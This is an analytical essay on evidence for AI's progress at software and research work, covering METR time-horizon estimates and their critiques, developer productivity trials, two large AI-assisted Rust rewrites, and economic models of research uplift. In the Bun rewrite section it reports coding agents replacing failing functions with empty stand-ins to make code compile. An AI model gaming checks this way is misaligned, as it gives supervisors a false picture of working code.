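The November update also included tasks with no automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

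Designing a good test of AI is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence about whether AI could take over that research. The designer has to write the code, work out what is worth measuring, and notice how a high score might mislead. However, a result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often designs by human researchers would pass the same graders. It also can't show whether models are getting closer to passing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though they remain weaker at these than at coding.

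METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when Mythos 5 chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise in an open-ended research task. The model also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult software tasks. By September METR was using three further tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Sunlight has an agent carry out open-ended research and write a report, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a contest to train a small language model quickly under tight limits, and *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation* tests conceptual reasoning.

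Sayash Kapoor, who expects people to keep deciding what to build, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the November results and welcomed the more creative tests. The results fit his view of what AI is currently bad at, but we can't tell from them whether it will stay bad at it.

### Too few long tasks, and too little human timing

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so estimates for the best models became very imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

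A few tasks can change such an estimate a lot. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. When it excluded those, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a few published research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR attributes the results to the model being unusually good at optimisation.

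*How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results included only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could deliberately raise its model's measured time horizon by training on such contests, without making the model much better at ordinary programming.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses come within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, so these errors tend to inflate the highest horizons. METR's rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, but any reduction from zero to 60% is plausible.

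The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final figures, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

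Doubling times are harder to shift because they depend on the ratio between models' horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between last year's model and this year's stays the same. An error changes the trend only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, their fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the graph shows. METR similarly worries that a consistent bias in its guesses for long tasks could distort the acceleration measured in 2025.

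So the estimate of any individual horizon is rough, but the rate of growth on this kind of task looks reliable. METR has always said that it mainly wanted to estimate the rate.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Unlike most programming jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, when it only shows progress on a particular set of programming tasks.

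Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But it had improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This suggests that messiness lowers AI's performance without slowing its improvement, at least within the range that METR tested, where even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

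Familiarity with the code also makes a large difference. When METR gave contractors some repair jobs from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR therefore compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take someone who knew the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The ratio comes from a small sample, but it is a bigger correction than any of the statistical ones. At the current pace, AI would take 8 to 15 months to make up the difference.

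METR can answer the criticism that its tasks are peculiar by pointing to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in science questions, maths contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but growing at a similar rate. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the fields studied.

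The critic replies, also in Transformer, that these tests share the faults of METR's own. Many rely on guesses about human times, their tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The objection is fair, because ten tests with the same bias aren't much better than one. Self-driving, the domain least like an exam with an answer key, improved much more slowly, with one doubling about every twenty months. The cross-domain evidence makes it unlikely that METR happened to choose an unusual set of tasks, but it can't show that work without a score follows the same trend.

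### Whether hours are a good scale

A deeper objection applies to nearly every test of AI. *General capability* argues that the relation between a test score and the ability we care about could be almost anything, so a steady rise in the score need not mean a steady rise in ability. Time horizons avoid part of this problem. A percentage score can't go above 100, so progress seems to stall as models approach it, while a horizon can keep growing as long as METR can supply longer tasks. Horizons are also measured in hours of work, a unit that has meaning outside the test.

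But doubling the time horizon from one hour to two might not be the same size of step as doubling it from ten hours to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check this, and let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between two minutes and thirty minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

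In version 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so leading models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the fast growth in those years may have reflected the scale more than improvement in the models. Growth since then has all been above thirty minutes, where Fithian's scale is nearly straight, so it is harder to attribute the recent pace to the scale.

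In other collections of tasks, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for AI. In January 2026 METR noted that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with how often a model succeeded at it, even though price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes. METR had no explanation for the lack of correlation.

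### Extending the trend

A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Starting from 27 hours, the arithmetic is simple:

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

At the current pace, AI would be able to finish programming tasks that take a person a work-month by late summer 2027, and a work-year by autumn 2028 rather than mid-2030 at the old pace. Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend in 2025 and expected AI to reach the work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. The current pace would get there more than a year before the start of that range.

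These dates don't depend much on the starting point. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, AI would need 1.2 more doublings, which would add about four months. The choice between the two doubling times matters far more, since it moves the date of a work-year horizon by 21 months. So the stronger objection to the extrapolation is that the pace may not last.

### Whether the trend should bend upward

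Exponential growth is a straight line on METR's graph, which has a logarithmic scale. Some forecasters think the line should curve upward, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR accepts that there is a good argument for this. An AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is going to exist. Later doublings might also require fewer new skills. A programmer who can manage a six-month project probably has most of the skills needed for a twelve-month one.

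*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the bend has already begun, and that METR's fixed 50% standard hides it. People, like AIs, fail more often on longer tasks. If 30% of people succeed at a certain twenty-hour task and an AI succeeds 40% of the time, the AI is ahead at that length, even though its 50% horizon is below twenty hours. The essay's measure is therefore the longest task at which AI is at least as reliable as people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period, and AI would reach human level at every length in about 2026 or 2027. The weak point is the human success rate, because METR found that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. An AI that succeeds more often than discouraged contractors may not be more reliable than a good engineer.

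Another possible explanation for the faster growth since 2024, given in *METR Time Horizons*, is that companies devoted a larger share of their compute to reinforcement learning. A company can raise that share very quickly while it is small but not once it is large, so the essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes this kind of training easiest. The November doubling time shows no slowdown yet, but a fitted trend would take time to show one.

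Past measurements can't settle what shape the growth takes. METR reports that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several shapes of growth that lead to very different futures. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing only the assumption about how the difficulty of each doubling grows can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

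### Which horizon would mean full automation

Nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs to automate software engineering, so even with a reliable date for a work-year horizon, we could not predict when that will happen.

A 50% success rate is too low for a lot of real work. METR says some tasks are worth handing over to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure does a lot of damage or is hard to spot. With the slope from the invented example above, the 98% horizon is 1/49 of the 50% horizon. A 27-hour horizon at 50% would then be about 33 minutes at 98%, and AI would need a 50% horizon of nearly a work-year to handle a 40-hour week with 98% reliability. The real figures could be quite different, because the curve is least reliable at its ends. To measure a 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length. Almost none of them could be faulty,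 because if 2% were impossible, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

Even the 80% figures are disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are too long by an order of magnitude, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a one-hour task of typical difficulty will average less than 80% across all one-hour tasks. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it. METR's own alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon instead, in some cases doubling it.

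The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. People rarely spend a year on a programming task without talking to anybody, and METR has no tasks in which the AI interacts with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an engineer who meets a manager every week, or one who works with no guidance. The tests don't distinguish between these very different abilities.

On the other hand, automating software engineering might not require a very long time horizon. Companies already divide large projects into pieces that one person can finish in a few days. If AI could divide projects the same way, check each piece and fit the pieces together, a horizon of a week or two might be enough to build almost anything. But dividing up a project well takes the kind of judgement that METR's automatically scored tasks mostly don't test.

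Doubling the horizon also does not halve the human work that remains. An AI that can do longer tasks may need help half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. METR says that to turn a horizon into time saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. They would need logs from programming tools or screen recordings of people at work.

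## Checking test results against real software work

The most direct way to find out whether AI's skill on tests carries over to ordinary work is to choose at random which tasks programmers may use AI for, and to time them on every task. Random choice separates the effect of AI from everything else that makes a task quick or slow. Weaker evidence comes from experts' grades of AI's attempts at real tasks, studies of individual projects, programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them, and companies' counts of how much code AI writes. Forecasters need this weaker evidence because the best experiment is out of date and the attempt to repeat it had problems.

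### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the experiment for METR between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR fixed the list of tasks before each coin flip, so producing longer code or splitting one job into several could not inflate AI's measured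 benefit.

In a trial with software developers, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible reasons AI slowed developers down and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these conditions favour people over AI, and Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. This fits METR's other finding that newcomers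 take many times as long as maintainers on the same repairs, so an AI might save a newcomer a day without saving a maintainer any time.

Becker and colleagues also had early evidence of why test scores exaggerate usefulness. On several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a similar later finding that software maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports.

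The 19% figure is out of date, because time horizons have grown about thirtyfold since the trial. But the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points right after weeks of using it, and better models may not make people better at judging their own speed.

### Why the follow-up gave an unreliable signal

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. It collected data on more than 800 tasks and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

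| Developers | Period | Time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. However, METR thinks AI probably helped more than these results indicate, because a growing share of developers refused to do half their tasks without it, and so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50,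 which probably made refusing easier.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight take nine and a half hours each and two take one hour each. If the developer submits all ten, the trial will find that AI saves 22% of the time, but if the developer withholds the two that AI speeds up most, it will find a saving of only 5%.

METR's data provide some evidence for this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The 12% gain is still modest, but nobody can estimate the gain on tasks that developers never submitted.

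Most of the other problems also lead to underestimates of how much AI helps. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. But some developers chose tasks that suited AI when they could use it, so the time they saved may overstate the value they gained.

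METR concluded that developers were probably getting a larger speed-up from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI, which shows that they like working with it but not whether the speed-up is large or small. In the first trial, developers were sure that AI was helping when it was slowing them down, and some told METR that working with AI took less effort.

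The trial also began too early to tell us much about current tools. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, places a jump in coding agents' abilities in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back but make the work less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would probably lead even more of them to refuse to take part.

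### Grading AI on an employer's own tasks

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead compare AI's work to a standard an employer already applies to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees.

No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A forecaster who looked only at the index would have missed this difference in how well the models did the work.

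On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. These are mostly failures of judgement, like the useless test designs that METR's researchers saw in the same month. However, two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a reason to be careful with figures that depend on AI graders, including Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development.

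Epoch is a research group, so its test is better evidence about automating research than about automating programming. A pass mark can also hide progress, since a model that improves from 40% to 82% fails both times if the pass mark is higher. An employer needs to know how long a person takes to bring the AI's work up to standard. A model that fails every task is still very useful if an hour of corrections saves a week of work, but it saves very little if the person has to redo the analysis to find its errors.

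### Two very large rewrites

Case studies have no comparison group, and companies are more likely to publicise their successes than their failures. But in 2026 two teams used AI to rewrite very large programs so quickly that the lack of a comparison group matters less.

Bun is a widely used program that runs, tests and packages JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is not a neutral source.

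The old version had 535,496 lines of code and kept having memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler detects before a program runs. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. At the peak, about 64 copies were working at once.

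None of the first draft worked. The agents then cleared about 16,000 compiler errors and fixed failing tests until the new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, roughly a hundred times the human working time the project took. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the agents would have cut the human working time needed by about 90%.

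The agents needed a supervisor. Early on, they kept interfering with each other's files until Sumner changed their instructions. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

The 11 days also ended when the new code passed its tests, before it was ready for release. Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced. In one, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of released versions, so the program worked for developers but broke for users. By June, Anthropic was using the new version inside Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who doesn't work at Anthropic, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

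In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code would catch them in a million lines of unreviewed new code. He is right that passing the tests doesn't make the new version correct, but a port only has to behave as well as the old program did, and the tests are much better evidence of that. Kelley also points out that Sumner's team made Bun smaller partly through work it could have done in Zig, so not every improvement is due to the rewrite. He had doubted that the technology could manage such a port, but he accepts that it did.

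GitHub's rewrite was slower but done in stages. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that one engineer, Stephen Toub, led the port of the software that runs GitHub's coding agent to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. Teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other programs, but nobody read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced the old program piece by piece through 128 sets of changes and kept releasing new versions throughout. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

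Line counts are a poor measure of the work these projects involved. In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) used a language model to translate a coding agent from Rust to Python, and the code went from 648,000 lines to 41,000.

### Why rewriting is easier than building something new

Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours of work, more than 200 times the longest horizon METR has measured for a public model. The two results are compatible because the Bun port was mostly a very large number of short tasks, which METR doesn't count as one long task. Sumner could divide the work this way because he was rewriting an existing program.

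The old program served as the specification for the new one, so agents could read it to find out what a function should do. Brooks's difficulty, that clients don't know what they want until they have tried a version, hardly arose because people had been using Bun for years. Sumner also kept the old structure so that the agents could translate one file at a time without redesigning anything. Because Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, they could check both versions.

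The speed of the work also helped, because the old version had little time to change in 11 days. Rewrites by hand tend to overrun because programmers keep adding features to the old version and then have to add them to the new one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into two years or more.

Agents can also write new software. OpenAI describes a project that began with an empty repository. After five months it had about a million lines of code, and three engineers directing agents had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. This took 15 engineer-months, while Sumner produced a similar amount of code in 11 days. Better models must explain some of the difference, because OpenAI's project began with GPT-5. OpenAI's engineers also had to work out what they were building as they went.

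Success is also harder to judge for new software. The Bun port succeeded if the new program did what the old one did, but a new product has to do something people want, which a count of merged changes doesn't measure. A company could give a new project some of the advantages of a rewrite by writing a detailed specification and a full set of tests before the agents start. AI could help with this, but somebody would have to decide what the tests should require, which isn't necessary in a rewrite.

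The rewrites are therefore strong evidence that AI can complete very large, well-specified projects when one good engineer supervises it. They provide much less evidence about how it would do without the specification or the engineer.

### What programmers report

Surveys are cheap and can cover far more people than trials. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and students, how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answer for the value of what they produced was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question.

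The speedup from AI can exceed the increase in the value of the work, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to the research, the week was barely more valuable than usual. The increase in value is more useful than the speedup for predicting how fast AI will progress.

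There are good reasons to think even the value figure is too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two, and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

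Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Participants in METR's first trial believed something close to this at about that time, although AI was actually slowing them down. But the respondents did a wider range of work, so AI may really have helped them. Their median estimate rose to 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar amount each year, the increase is more trustworthy than any single figure.

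### What a 90% share of code measures

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported the figure in a securities filing that October. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in such a filing, so this is better evidence than an executive's remark. The figure measures who wrote the code, and it shows that Anthropic's engineers now write little of it by hand.

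Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose engineers used to write 100 lines a day and still do, while Claude adds 900 lines of charts and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. Claude's share is 90%, but the engineers have as much to do as before. In reality, Claude has clearly taken over a lot of work that engineers used to do, but we can't tell how much from the share alone.

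Developers can write more code and still work more slowly. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer than they did without it. Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) argues that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research.

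Anthropic is also far from typical. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Code had written about 4% of changes on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. That figure leaves out other companies' agents and includes changes by many people who don't use AI. What happens inside AI companies matters more for forecasting an intelligence explosion, while what happens elsewhere matters more for forecasting the job market.

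### Whether engineers are being replaced

The two rewrites largely fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that people will keep deciding what to build and being responsible for the result. Sumner chose to change Bun's language, and decided how closely the new version should follow the old one and when to merge it. Epoch's results also fit, because the models it tested were bad at working out which findings mattered.

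Neither project seems to have put an engineer out of work. Sumner says that without AI he would have kept the old code and continued fixing its bugs. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". The agents did work that nobody would otherwise have paid for. If cheaper software leads companies to want much more of it, they could employ as many engineers as before, even though each project needs fewer.

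The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the rewrites needed very little human work for their size. One engineer supervised what would have been three engineer-years of work. Nobody read all of GitHub's new code, so its engineers already take responsibility for software they trust partly because of automated tests. If that is enough for a company to stand behind its software, delivering it needs much less human time than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and better AI reviewers could reduce that time further. Their case would then depend mainly on people remaining better than AI at deciding what to build. The evidence so far supports them on this, but it comes from current models, and their "won't" is also a prediction about future ones.

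It would be more informative to record how many hours people spend specifying, supervising and reviewing each project, and to compare similar projects as models improve, than to count employed engineers. Employment can't settle the disagreement because companies might hire more engineers while AI does nearly all of the engineering, or lay them off because of a recession. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that the hours people spend on each project will stop falling well before they reach zero, including on new products that have no old version to copy.

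## Converting more code into faster AI research

Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. How much this increase speeds up research depends on how much of their time researchers spend on work other than coding, and whether extra code can replace any of that work.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. If coding takes up a share *a* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

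1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten days, half of them spent coding. If coding becomes eight times as fast, those five days shrink to fifteen hours and the whole project takes about 5.6 days, which makes it 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would take five days, so output could at most double. This last case is the formula Brooks used, with the coding speedup *s* set to infinity.

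The calculation assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every project needs the same amount of code as before. But researchers can use more code per project when it takes little effort to produce. For example, a team that would once have spent an afternoon deciding which of two experiments to run can build both.

The eightfold figure is evidence that the proportions changed. With fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Either Anthropic's staff found uses for much more code per project, or a lot of the new code was not worth writing.

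### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the research

In July 2026 Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate researcher uplift from the amount of code. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of three means AI helps the company as much as if every researcher did everything three times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings.

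The simplest of the models is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the two kinds of work together:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If the amount of code increases by a factor of M and the other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of M^β. With β at one half, each doubling of the code raises output by 41%, and an eightfold increase multiplies output by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

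The uplift depends heavily on β. It would be 2 if β were a third, which is Narayanan's estimate for software engineers, and 4 if researchers spent two-thirds of their time coding. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eight

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work, is 1. When σ is zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine, where one can easily replace the other. Nobody knows the true value of σ for AI research.

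Kwa therefore also uses a more general function, called CES for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [β C^ρ + (1 − β) N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, and C and N are the amounts of code and other work, all relative to their levels before AI. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, two more equations follow:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

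M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is researcher uplift. The coding uplift, g, is how many times as much code a person produces in an hour of coding. It differs from M, the increase in total code, because people change how many hours they spend coding. When σ is exactly 1, the equations reduce to the Cobb-Douglas result. For any other σ, one can put in M = 8 and solve for g and U:

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
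|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

An eightfold increase in code output implies nearly the same researcher uplift whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their day coding, and a much smaller coding uplift is enough to explain the same output.

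This is a coincidence of the number eight. For elasticities near 1,

ln U ≈ β ln M + β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

A higher elasticity has two opposing effects in the bracket. It makes extra code worth more, which adds (ln M)²/2, but it also reduces the coding uplift needed to explain the observed output, which subtracts ln M. These effects cancel when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4. At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so raising σ by one changes U by about 2%.

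Anthropic reported that its staff produced eight times as much code. If it had instead reported that coding was eight times as fast, the same formulas would give an uplift anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The amount of code is more informative because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out very low elasticities. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he considers implausible.

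### The 45-fold figure

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing in autumn 2026 gave a much larger number. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the filings, which put average daily code per engineer in the three months to 30 September 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

The two figures have different baselines. Anthropic's June essay gives the baseline for the eightfold figure as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The choice of years can't explain much of the difference between 8 and 45, though, because output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. Code per person reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. At the average growth rate of the last two of those quarters, it would have reached about 14 times in the third quarter of 2026.

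Either growth suddenly became much faster, or Anthropic counted something different. The eightfold figure measures merged code per person who had contributed any in the past twelve months, while the later figure is per engineer. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of generated code that reaches production without human changes.

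If the 45-fold figure is comparable, the formulas no longer give one clear answer. The results below are a new calculation, not estimates by Kwa or Anthropic. They use Kwa's equations with M = 45 and β still at one half.

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift g | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
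| 1.5 | 27 | 84% | 9.6 |
| 2 | 23 | 96% | 12.2 |

At M = 45 the bracketed term in the approximation is 3.4 instead of 0.08, so the result is about forty times as sensitive to the elasticity. The extreme rows look unlikely, since in them researchers spend almost none or almost all of their time coding. The three middle rows still range from about 5 to nearly 10.

Every row also requires a very high coding uplift. People who used to code for half their working time can at most double their coding hours, so producing 45 times as much code requires at least 22.5 times as much per coding hour. An engineer directing many agents at once could produce that much, but is less likely to be able to ensure that all of it is worth having.

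### Whether the new code is worth as much as the old

These calculations treat a line of code written in 2026 as equal to a line written by hand in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and there are several reasons to agree.

AI often uses more lines of code than people do for the same task. Kwa found that ten developers in METR's 2025 trial added about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks done with AI as on tasks done without it (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, the real increase is 4.4 times instead of 8, and the uplift is about 2.1. However, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Padding can therefore explain much of the rise to that point but not much of the later rise to 8 times, unless newer models pad their code much more or people have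 stopped reading what they merge.

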